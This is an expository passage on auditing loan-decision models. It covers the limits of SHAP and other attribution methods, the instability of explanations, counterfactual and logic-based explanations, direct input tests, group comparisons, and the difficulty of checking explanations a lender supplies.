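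The theorem has two conditions. First, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments joined end to end. Common neural networks can represent these functions. Second, the auditor's question must be local compared with the baseline, meaning that some of the baseline population has incomes outside the range the auditor is asking about.

The proof generalises the table. It uses a model whose output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. Linearity makes income's attribution depend only on income's own effect, and completeness makes it equal to that effect at the applicant's income minus its average over the baseline. However the model behaves between £35,000 and £45,000, changing income's effect outside that range can move the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, to any value. Models C and D are models B and A,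 respectively, with income's effect changed outside that range.

There are therefore always two models with identical attributions, one flat near the applicant and the other rising. The test uses the same numbers for both, so it rejects the null with the same probability, q. It is right about the rising model with probability q and about the flat one with probability 1 − q. Its guaranteed sensitivity is therefore at most q and its guaranteed specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

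The theorem does not apply to a plain gradient, because a plain gradient is not complete. At £40,000 the gradient is 0.1 per £1,000 under Models B and C and zero under Models A and D, which is correct in all four cases. However, it describes the model only at incomes very close to the applicant's own. An applicant earning £34,000 under Model B has a gradient of zero, although another £2,000 would raise the probability to 0.1. The theorem does not apply to linear models either, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its slope cannot differ outside the range.

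The theorem shows that one cannot reliably infer a model's response near the case from the attributions of a method that is complete and linear. Some later descriptions of the theorem are wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

### Whether the worst case matters in practice

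The theorem concerns the worst case, so a single pair of models that serves as a counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. A defender of attribution methods can reply that lenders fit their models to data rather than using arbitrary ones, and that fitted models may be regular enough for attributions to usually be a good guide.

This is right in principle. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender's model resembles Model B, with a probability that climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over a band £10,000 wide, but does not know where between £20,000 and £60,000 the band lies. The baseline average is then always 0.5. If the applicant's £40,000 is below the band, the attribution is −0.5, and if it is above the band, +0.5. In both cases a slight raise usually changes nothing. If the £40,000 is inside the band, the attribution is between these values and a slight raise helps. The auditor can therefore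 tell almost perfectly from the attribution whether a slight raise would help, but one who assumed that large attributions mark the inputs that matter would draw the opposite conclusion. To read the attribution correctly, the auditor has to know the shape of the model, which is a large part of what the audit was meant to find out.

A more ordinary restriction may not help at all. For example, a lender could require that the probability of approval never falls as income rises. This rules out Models C and D but not A and B, the pair with an attribution of zero.

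Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how attributions perform on the models that training actually produces. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features, and compared the results with how each network behaved near the case. One of the recourse experiments used data on wine quality, and one of the spurious features experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the paper's plots, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, as they would with random guessing.

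Some of the tests were right more than half the time, but none was more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. If a network is flat in 80% of cases, for example, someone who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time.

The worst-case objection therefore fails for these networks, which nobody had designed as difficult cases. The experiments are weaker evidence about models built from decision trees, which lenders also use, and about simple scorecards. An auditor with black-box access can test the effect of income directly by resubmitting the application with a different income, without first settling whether the findings apply to the model.

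### Different methods, different reasons

Checking one attribution method against another may not give an auditor more confidence, because the methods tend to disagree. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

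*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared global rankings from SHAP and LIME for a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owned their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reported only its top reason could therefore change that reason by switching methods.

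Sarpong and Commey caution against concluding from such disagreement that one of the methods is wrong. In their view, disagreement is informative only when the methods share a baseline, a value function, a path and a way of altering the case. Otherwise the methods measure different things, so agreement would be strange. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, with the features defined at the same level of detail, and then comparing the value functions.

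This defends the methods well, but it doesn't help a lender that has published one ranking as *the* reasons for a refusal. If several correct calculations give different leading reasons, the lender has to show why the audit criterion requires the one it used. Agreement between methods also has limits as evidence. In the one-input example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give an attribution of exactly zero for Model B, and anyone who concluded from this that income made no difference would be wrong in two ways.

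Data preparation can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one of its inputs, age, into bands before calculating the attributions. For Kernel SHAP, this amounts to explaining the same model for a person with a rounded age, against a population with rounded ages. The SHAP attribution for age shifted by more than its normal variation between runs in all six conditions. LIME's did so in only two, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeated runs, so real changes were harder to detect. Banding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the condition, had a large change in their SHAP attribution while their predicted class stayed the same.

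### Running the same explanation again

Two explanations can differ even when the method, the model and the applicant are the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that refuses a loan with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history.

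Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person in four datasets, drawing a new background sample of 100 cases each time. They chose 100 because the official SHAP tutorials commonly use it. The top-ranked feature was much more stable in some datasets than in others. For an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs on German Credit, a dataset of 988 loan applicants. It ranked first in only 70.2% of runs on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 records. Two runs for the same person on that dataset gave different top features 42.9% of the time.

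Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore 1,024 subsets of features, and the calculation was allowed to use that many. Most of the variation presumably comes from the choice of 100 background cases, since incomplete sampling of subsets is an unlikely cause. A lender could remove this variation by using the same 100 cases every time, but the explanation would still depend on an arbitrary sample.

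Choosing the background cases more carefully gives mixed results. With CTE, which tries to pick a representative sample, two runs still disagreed about the leading feature 32.0% of the time. Another common approach replaces the background with a few averages of similar cases. This made the runs much more alike, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than a randomised reference level in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. An auditor who checked only whether the lender's explanations were stable would still have preferred this approach.

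Whether attributions appear stable also depends on how stability is measured. When Hwang and colleagues measured the numerical distance between two sets of contributions, almost none of the differences exceeded the reference level, even though the order of the features changed. Nearly equal contributions can swap places after a tiny shift. A lender that sends applicants a ranked list of reasons needs the order to be stable.

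A larger background sample makes SHAP's feature rankings more stable. Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on medical data, and counted a pair of features as unstable if their order flipped more than 10% of the time. With 50 background cases, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. With 200 cases, 4% were unstable, but this took four times as much computation. The added computation is an obstacle, since a single SHAP run for 9,000 people in Hwang and colleagues' study took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

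### Training the model again

Caraker and colleagues then trained the same type of network 20 times with different random seeds. This time 87% of the pairs were unstable. On a small dataset like this one (569 patients), retraining changes the explanations far more than resampling the background does. Hwang and colleagues found the same tendency on their smaller datasets but the opposite on their larger ones.

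When two features carry nearly the same information, chance events in training determine which one the model relies on. An accurate ranking of the features must therefore change from one trained model to the next. Caraker and colleagues prove that under these conditions no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, which they define as ordering every feature without ties.

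Caraker and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in 77 public datasets. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. Datasets with many features nearly always met this criterion because one such pair was enough. They call the 68% a conservative estimate, although they give conflicting figures, 60% and 32%, for the survey's power to detect a rate of order changes above 10%.

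Their simulation of loan refusals is closer to what an auditor would examine. It had 10,000 applications and 25 models, and the inputs included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the researchers used. However, the most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would give an applicant much the same information, whereas a swap between income and postcode would be far more serious.

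Correlation between features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, none of which had an unstable ranking. The features in each pair differed clearly in importance, so retraining the model did not reverse their order.

The type of model can affect SHAP rankings more than the seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the rankings of models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 pairwise comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Rankings usually agreed closely between models of the same type, but often not between tree-based and linear models. This conflicts less with the 68% figure than it seems to, because two rankings can have a high overall correlation even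 if a few neighbouring features swap places.

"Identical predictions" here means the same yes-or-no answers. Two models can refuse the same applicants while giving them different scores, or respond differently to applicants outside the dataset, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Even so, the disagreement means that a lender can't show that its model refuses people for the same reasons as an approved one merely by showing that both refuse the same people.

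Similar problems occur outside lending. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify heart traces. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52.

An attribution can still be right about the model the lender used. An auditor investigating one refusal needs an explanation of that model, so it does not matter that another training run would have produced a different model. It does matter when the auditor wants to draw a more general conclusion. A finding that income drove last quarter's refusals does not carry over to a retrained model, and income may have been the leading reason because of chance in training rather than because the data required it.

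Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are indistinguishable. They suggest that lenders use the averaged ranking to give reasons for refusals. This ranking is more stable than a single model's, but it describes a group of models, and only one model refused the applicant. If that model relied on postcode while most of the others relied on income, the average could hide the reliance on postcode that the auditor is looking for.

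### From the model to the world

Another mistake is to treat an accurate description of a model as a fact about borrowers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. These papers typically claimed that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, or that one feature matters more to it than another.

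In the loan example, every extra £1,000 of income raises the score by a point. Income still contributed −5 points to the refused applicant's score, because the applicant's income was below average. An applicant earning £45,000 would get +10 from the same formula. A claim of the first kind, that income lowers the score, would therefore be false despite the minus sign. SHAP measures what Ragodos and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call situational importance.

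Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the true relationships were linear and known, then trained models on it and explained them. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, often even in direction, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The mismatch occurred even when the model predicted well and all the relevant features were present and independent of each other. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average improved the match, but combining SHAP with LIME did not.

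A model can also make good use of an input that has no relationship with the outcome. Imagine that repayment depends only on a borrower's regular pay, and that bonuses are unrelated to it. The lender records total income and bonus, but not regular pay. A sensible model would subtract one from the other:

score = total income − bonus (both in £1,000s)

The average borrower has a total income of £35,000, including a bonus of £5,000. An applicant with a total income of £40,000, including a bonus of £10,000, has the same regular pay of £30,000, so the applicant's score is also average. SHAP attributes +5 to total income and −5 to the bonus. Both values describe the model correctly. But people with large bonuses repay just as reliably as everyone else, so a lender would be wrong to treat the −5 as evidence against bonuses.

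Statisticians call an input like the bonus a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites research showing that Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give weight to such variables. Changing the value function does not solve the problem, because the result covers both the marginal and the conditional version of SHAP.

Ragodos and colleagues would still let researchers use attributions to suggest hypotheses, which they should then test on the data. The lender's list of districts should be tested in the same way. If the lender defends the list with a chart that ranks postcode among the strongest factors, the chart shows at most that the model relies on postcode. The auditor has to check the loan records to find out whether people in the listed districts default more often than others with the same income and debt. Even those records are incomplete, because they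 can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

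## Counterfactual explanations, logical explanations and direct tests

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, close to the original, that would have received a different decision. An auditor can use one to find out what would have reversed a refusal, without needing attributions. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) recommended that companies give these explanations to the people their automated decisions affect. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation does not require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

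Wachter and colleagues find the changed input x′ by minimising

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance from the original input x. The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output. The computer repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to y′. A search like this can stop at an answer that is not the nearest, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) describes a more exact method. It translates the model and the distance into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. By repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, the method gets as close to the nearest counterfactual as the analyst wants.

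### Choosing the distance

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how the analyst measures distance. The refused applicant, with an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000, was 7 points short. If the postcode stays the same, three common measures give different answers:

| Measure of distance | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | Either £7,000 more income or £7,000 less debt |
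| Sum of the changes (Manhattan distance) | Any split of £7,000 between more income and less debt |
| Straight line (Euclidean distance) | £3,500 more income and £3,500 less debt |

The analyst also has to put different inputs on a common scale. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that most researchers divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the training data. If that figure is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, then £7,000 of income counts as 0.7 and £7,000 of debt as 1.75, so the explanation recommends a higher income because that is the smaller scaled change. A lender whose customers have similar incomes but very different debts would recommend paying off debt. The paper points out that a year in the same job could be equivalent to $5,000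 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for the closest inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured closeness by plain Euclidean distance, one student's earlier grade average had to rise from 3.3 to 4.4, while the exam score barely changed. After they divided each input by its standard deviation, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score had to rise from 30.5 to 33.

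### Impossible people and multiple answers

In the same experiment, the data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned impossible values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each allowed value and keeping the closer result.

Later methods add two kinds of constraint, both described in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) and *GeCo* (2021). Plausibility constraints require the changed input to resemble real people, and feasibility constraints limit the search to changes the person could make. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues warn in *FACE* (2019) that without these constraints, a life insurer's system might advise a severely disabled applicant to do more sport.

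However, feasibility constraints can hide discrimination from an auditor. If a woman would have got the loan had she been a man, a feasibility constraint excludes that counterfactual because she can't act on it. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations chosen because the change is easy may conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and lead applicants to think they controlled the outcome. An auditor should therefore ask for counterfactuals without feasibility constraints, or at least for a list of the inputs the search couldn't change.

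Even a feasible change may not alter the decision, because changing one input can change others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job gains income but loses their length of service, which many credit models also count. The counterfactual is then poor advice, but it can still describe the model correctly. The auditor can check this by submitting the changed application.

Another objection is that one decision usually has many counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant who is 25 and earns €25,000. The model would approve the same person at 35 with €65,000, at 60 with €80,000, or at 70 with no change in income. The first is closest to the applicant's actual profile when the analyst puts age and income on comparable scales, while the third changes the fewest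 inputs.

The answer can also depend on chance. One version of DiCE, a widely used tool, replaces one randomly chosen input with another person's value, then tries two inputs, then three, and stops at the first approval. Hinns and colleagues found that the average number of changed inputs varied more when they ran this version with different random seeds than when they retrained the model with different seeds.

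*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual sufficient for contesting a decision. It suggests letting people choose several counterfactuals to request, but acknowledges that they need to know what kind of evidence to look for.

Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and an input that one of them leaves unchanged may still have affected the outcome. An auditor who sees only the advice to earn £37,000 cannot tell from it whether the postcode played a part.

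### What one exact counterfactual reveals

There is a special case in which unchanged inputs are informative. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and approves the application if the total is at least zero. In symbols, it approves when w·x + b ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights. The boundary between approval and refusal is then flat, and the shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. The weights point in exactly that direction, so the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance satisfies

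x′ − x = −[ (w·x + b) / ‖w‖² ] × w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each input changes in proportion to its weight, and an input with a weight of zero does not change at all.

In the loan model, the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, both in £1,000s, and −15 for living in a listed district, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant is 7 points short and the squares of the weights add up to 227, so the nearest counterfactual changes each input by 7/227, or about 0.031, times its weight. This gives £31 more income, £31 less debt, and a district that is 54% listed. No such district exists, so the explanation is useless to the applicant. But the auditor can work out the correct ratio of the district and income weights from it, because the district input changed 15 times as much as income, and in the opposite direction.

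If the analyst allows only real districts, the nearest counterfactual moves the applicant to an unlisted district and leaves income and debt unchanged, although both have weights. Manhattan distance has a similar effect because it tends to put the whole change into one input. Both choices make the counterfactual easier to read but prevent it from revealing the weights.

### XAudit

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, used this result to study how much explanations can speed up an audit. In their set-up, a data scientist holds a confidential model, and an auditor knows its type. The auditor submits one input at a time and receives the decision and an explanation. The paper assumes both are truthful. After each answer, the auditor either continues or stops with a verdict of yes or no.

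The auditor must decide whether the model is sensitive to one input, such as postcode. A pair of applications that differ only in that input is responsive if the two receive different decisions. If the share of responsive pairs is above ε, the auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is zero, the auditor must always answer no. There is no guarantee when the share is above zero but no more than ε.

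Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs until the model's decisions differ within a pair. This works for any model and takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs. For a linear classifier, the auditor can instead choose each query to narrow down the weights, which takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries for d inputs. With the exact nearest counterfactual, one query is enough, because the auditor only needs to check whether the input in question changed.

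Other explanations help less. An anchor gives a range for each input, and the model almost always makes the same decision when every input is within its range. Yadav and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, anchors give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone. More typical anchors did help in their experiments, and on the Adult census dataset the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well.

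For decision trees, the explanation is the path that the application took through the tree. If the path includes a question about the input under audit, the auditor answers yes. Otherwise, the auditor picks a question on the path, changes the application so that it goes the other way, and submits it again, skipping applications that would follow a path already seen. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

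| Dataset and input under audit | Tree depth | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison somewhat favours the path method because that method can stop on weaker evidence. A tree can split on sex and reach the same decision on both branches, so finding the split on a path does not show that sex changes any decision. Random testing stops only when a decision has changed. An auditor who finds a split on sex should therefore also submit a matching pair to check whether the decision changes.

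The one-query result also holds only if the auditor is right that the model is linear. If the boundary is curved, the nearest counterfactual shows the model's direction at only one point on the boundary, and an input that makes no difference there may decide the outcome for other applicants.

### Inputs that guarantee a decision

Logic-based explanations of the refusal can be abductive or contrastive. An abductive explanation, which some researchers call a sufficient reason, is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the set would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed while the rest stayed the same.

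A second applicant from a listed district has an income of £20,000 and debts of £5,000. The score is 50 + 20 − 5 − 15 = 50, so the lender refuses the application. With no debt, the score would be 55, which is still a refusal. Income and postcode together therefore guarantee the refusal, whatever the applicant's debts. If the lender had blamed those debts in its letter, the auditor could reject that reason outright.

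For the original applicant, changing any one of the three inputs could reverse the decision, so only all three together guarantee it. An explanation that lists every input is true but not very useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that critics often object to strict guarantees for this reason. Many researchers now accept a set of inputs that preserves the decision with a chosen probability. For example, if 95% of people with the applicant's income and postcode owe more than £5,000, those two inputs are enough for a 95% guarantee.

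Exact answers can take a lot of computing. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the model grows. Finding the smallest contrastive set is easy for trees but NP-hard for networks. A set that is merely minimal is easier to find in a tree, because the algorithm doesn't have to rule out smaller sets made of different inputs.

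*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that, for a neural network, even checking whether a given set guarantees the decision is NP-complete. *FAME* (2026) avoids this problem by analysing a simplified version of the network. It produced approximate explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, for which exact methods were impractical. The lender's model has only three inputs, so these limits matter little. To check that income and postcode guarantee the second applicant's refusal, the auditor only has to try 100 levels of debt.

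### A case in which SHAP ranks irrelevant inputs first

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, compared logic-based explanations with SHAP on a small decision tree. The tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up:

- Honours students: 1.
- Other students who study arts: 7 if they come from an urban household, 4 if not.
- Everyone else: 0.

Consider an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, and only a change in honours status could alter it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calculate the exact SHAP scores for this student:

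| Input | SHAP score | Needed to guarantee the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | Yes |
| Household | 0.083 | No |
| Field of study | −0.5 | No |

The average prediction over all 12 combinations of inputs is 17/12. If honours status is the first input known, the expected prediction falls to 1. If the field of study is known first, the expected prediction is ½, and honours status then raises it to 1. Weighted over all the orders, these rises and falls cancel, so honours status gets a score of zero. If the tree predicted 3 and 2 activities for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would have the largest score, although nothing about honours students would have changed.

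The SHAP scores correctly divide the difference between this student's prediction, 1, and the average prediction, 17/12, which includes predictions for other students. But concluding from the zero score that honours status made no difference would be a mistake, and Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem would lead us to expect this. The scores make even less sense if the classes are only labels, such as loan products numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, because the average then depends on arbitrary numbers.

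The example is extreme. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs and found no such complete reversal. But milder mismatches were common, and the most frequent type occurred in more than 99% of the functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can have the highest score even in a yes-or-no classifier.

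Some of these mismatches arise only because importance is being defined in two different ways. The second loan applicant owes £5,000 less than average, so SHAP gives debt +5 points. That is correct for the score, even though no level of debt would have changed the refusal. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but basing the value function on whether a set of inputs preserves the prediction. In the student example, honours status would then get all the credit.

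### Changing one input at a time

In a direct test, the auditor resubmits a refused application with one input changed and the rest held fixed. The result shows whether that change would have reversed the refusal.

To test a general claim, such as that postcode never changes a decision, the auditor repeats this for a random sample of applicants. One changed decision disproves the claim. If none change, the auditor can still put a limit on how common such changes are. If the decision would change for a share p of applicants, the probability of finding no changes among n random applicants is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, the smallest sample that brings this below 5% is 299 applicants (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495), and for any larger p the probability is lower. So 299 random cases with no changed decision support, at 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 1% of decisions would change.

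| Claim: the share of decisions that would change is below | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures assume that the auditor finds no changed decisions. An auditor who wants to allow one and still support the 1% claim needs 473 cases, and has to choose this allowance before starting. Each case takes two queries unless the lender's records already contain the original decision.

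A test that finds no effect can still miss a rare one. In XAudit's deepest credit tree, random testing took an average of 905 queries to find a decision that depended on sex. If each of those queries was a pair, about one pair in 905 would show the effect, and a sample of 299 pairs would miss it about 72% of the time. The limit also applies only to the population as a whole. If postcode changed 10% of decisions in a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the overall rate would be 0.5%.

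The auditor also has to choose the new value for the input. One applicant in five lives in a listed district, so if the auditor tests two postcodes taken from randomly chosen applicants, only 32% of tests would compare a listed district with an unlisted one. The other 68% could not reveal the deduction. An auditor who has seen the list can instead change every applicant's listing status.

### Matching the methods to the audit questions

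| Question | Counterfactual | Logic-based explanation | Direct test | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs influenced the refusal? | Some of them | Those that could matter to the decision | Each input tested | No |
| What would have reversed it? | Yes | Which inputs, but not by how much | Yes, if the auditor tries the right change | No |
| Forbidden input or proxy? | Forbidden input, if it appears | Forbidden input | Forbidden input, or the effect of a suspected proxy | Can point to a proxy |
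| Is the stated reason the real one? | Can disprove it | Can disprove it | Can disprove it | No |
| Unequal outcomes? | No | No | No | Yes |

For example, a counterfactual disproves the reason in the lender's letter by showing that the applicant's debts would have had to fall to £5,000, far below the 35% ceiling, for the lender to approve the loan.

### Proxies and comparisons between groups

Changing an applicant's ethnicity and checking whether the decision changes cannot reveal discrimination in the lender's model, because the model has no input for ethnicity. Even when a model does receive a protected trait, this test misses discrimination through proxies because it holds them fixed. If the auditor changes a woman's recorded sex to male but leaves her part-time job and career break on the application, those details can still count against her.

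Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply, and the groups have the same incomes and debts. Before the postcode deduction, 500 people in each group score 75 or more, 300 score from 60 to 74, and 200 score below 60. The 15-point deduction can change the decision only for the middle 300. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second live in listed districts, in every score band, the lender approves 500 + 120 = 620 people (62%) from the first group and 500 + 270 = 770 (77%) from the second.

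The auditor can find this gap only by comparing outcomes across groups. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proves that checking for equal approval rates requires less information than learning the model.

The auditor needs enough applicants to distinguish a real gap from chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points at 95% confidence. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats the comparison as a test in which the auditor examines one application at a time and stops once the evidence shows whether the gap is within an agreed tolerance. A large gap would then need fewer queries than one close to the tolerance.

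A direct test can help identify the cause of the gap. The auditor resubmits all 2,000 applications with the same unlisted postcode. The model now approves 800 people from each group, so the postcode deduction accounts for the whole gap. If incomes also differed between the groups, some of the gap would probably remain, and the auditor could test the other inputs in the same way.

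## Checking explanations supplied by the audited company

An auditor often receives explanations that the lender has made. The lender controls the model, the explanation method and its settings. It knows that a refused applicant could use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context because the lender and the applicant have opposing interests. A company that develops skin cancer software with doctors is in a cooperative context, since both sides want to find the software's faults.

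A lender can find an explanation that suits it without falsifying anything. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset, and they see no principled way to choose among them. Auditors cannot judge an explanation by how plausible it looks, either. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Companies can also deliberately produce explanations that hide the real basis of a model's decisions.

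### Comparing explanations with other decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what an auditor can check when the company cooperates very little. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision on each and the explanation for it, but cannot submit applications. Customers who pooled their decision letters would be in the same position.

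In this framework, a local explanation has two parts: a region that contains the applicant, and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. The lender's letter fits this description. Its region is everyone whose debts exceed 35% of their income, and its rule is that the model refuses them all. Three quantities describe such explanations:

- The local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree.
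- The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the share of the population inside the region, taking the smallest region among all the explanations.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 decisions, 200 of them on applicants above the 35% ceiling, and the lender approved 60 of those 200. The estimated local loss of the letter's explanation is 60/200, or 30%. If γ is 10%, the explanation fails, and the auditor can establish this without querying the model.

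A low local loss does not make an explanation useful. If the region contains only a refused applicant, the rule "refuse" is always right but reveals only the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low explainability loss as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a lender's explanations.

### Why small regions defeat the auditor

To estimate a local loss, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside the same region. The smaller the region, the fewer of them a random sample contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor can estimate the explainability loss from a sample of roughly

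1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

applicants, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the allowed error in the threshold, as a proportion of γ, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the final share. With γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all at 10%, and regions that each hold an eighth of the population, the formula gives about 80,000 applicants.

They also proved a lower bound. Write ε for the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations on which the procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of giving an inaccurate answer whenever the sample is no larger than

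c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ in both bounds. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and its constants are conservative, so it guarantees failure only for samples much smaller than 1/λ.

Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, and an explanation covers a range of each one wide enough to include half of all incomes, half of all debts and so on. The explanation applies only to applicants who fall within all 20 ranges, and the probability of that is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

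| Number of inputs | Share of applicants in the region | Random applicants needed to find 100 in the region, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 102,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 105 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | about 107 billion |

With 20 inputs and 10,000 random applicants, the chance that even one of them tests a particular applicant's explanation is about 1%.

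Pooling the evidence helps a little. If all 10,000 applicants have explanations with regions of this size, one applicant will fall inside another's region in about 95 cases. The auditor could use these cases to estimate the average local loss, and would notice if most of the explanations were wrong. But almost no region would contain two of these cases. If a tenth of the 95 contradicted the rule, the auditor could not tell whether every explanation was wrong for a tenth of its region or a tenth of the explanations were entirely wrong. The explainability loss is meant to distinguish these two situations. With 100 inputs, the auditor would not have even these 95 cases.

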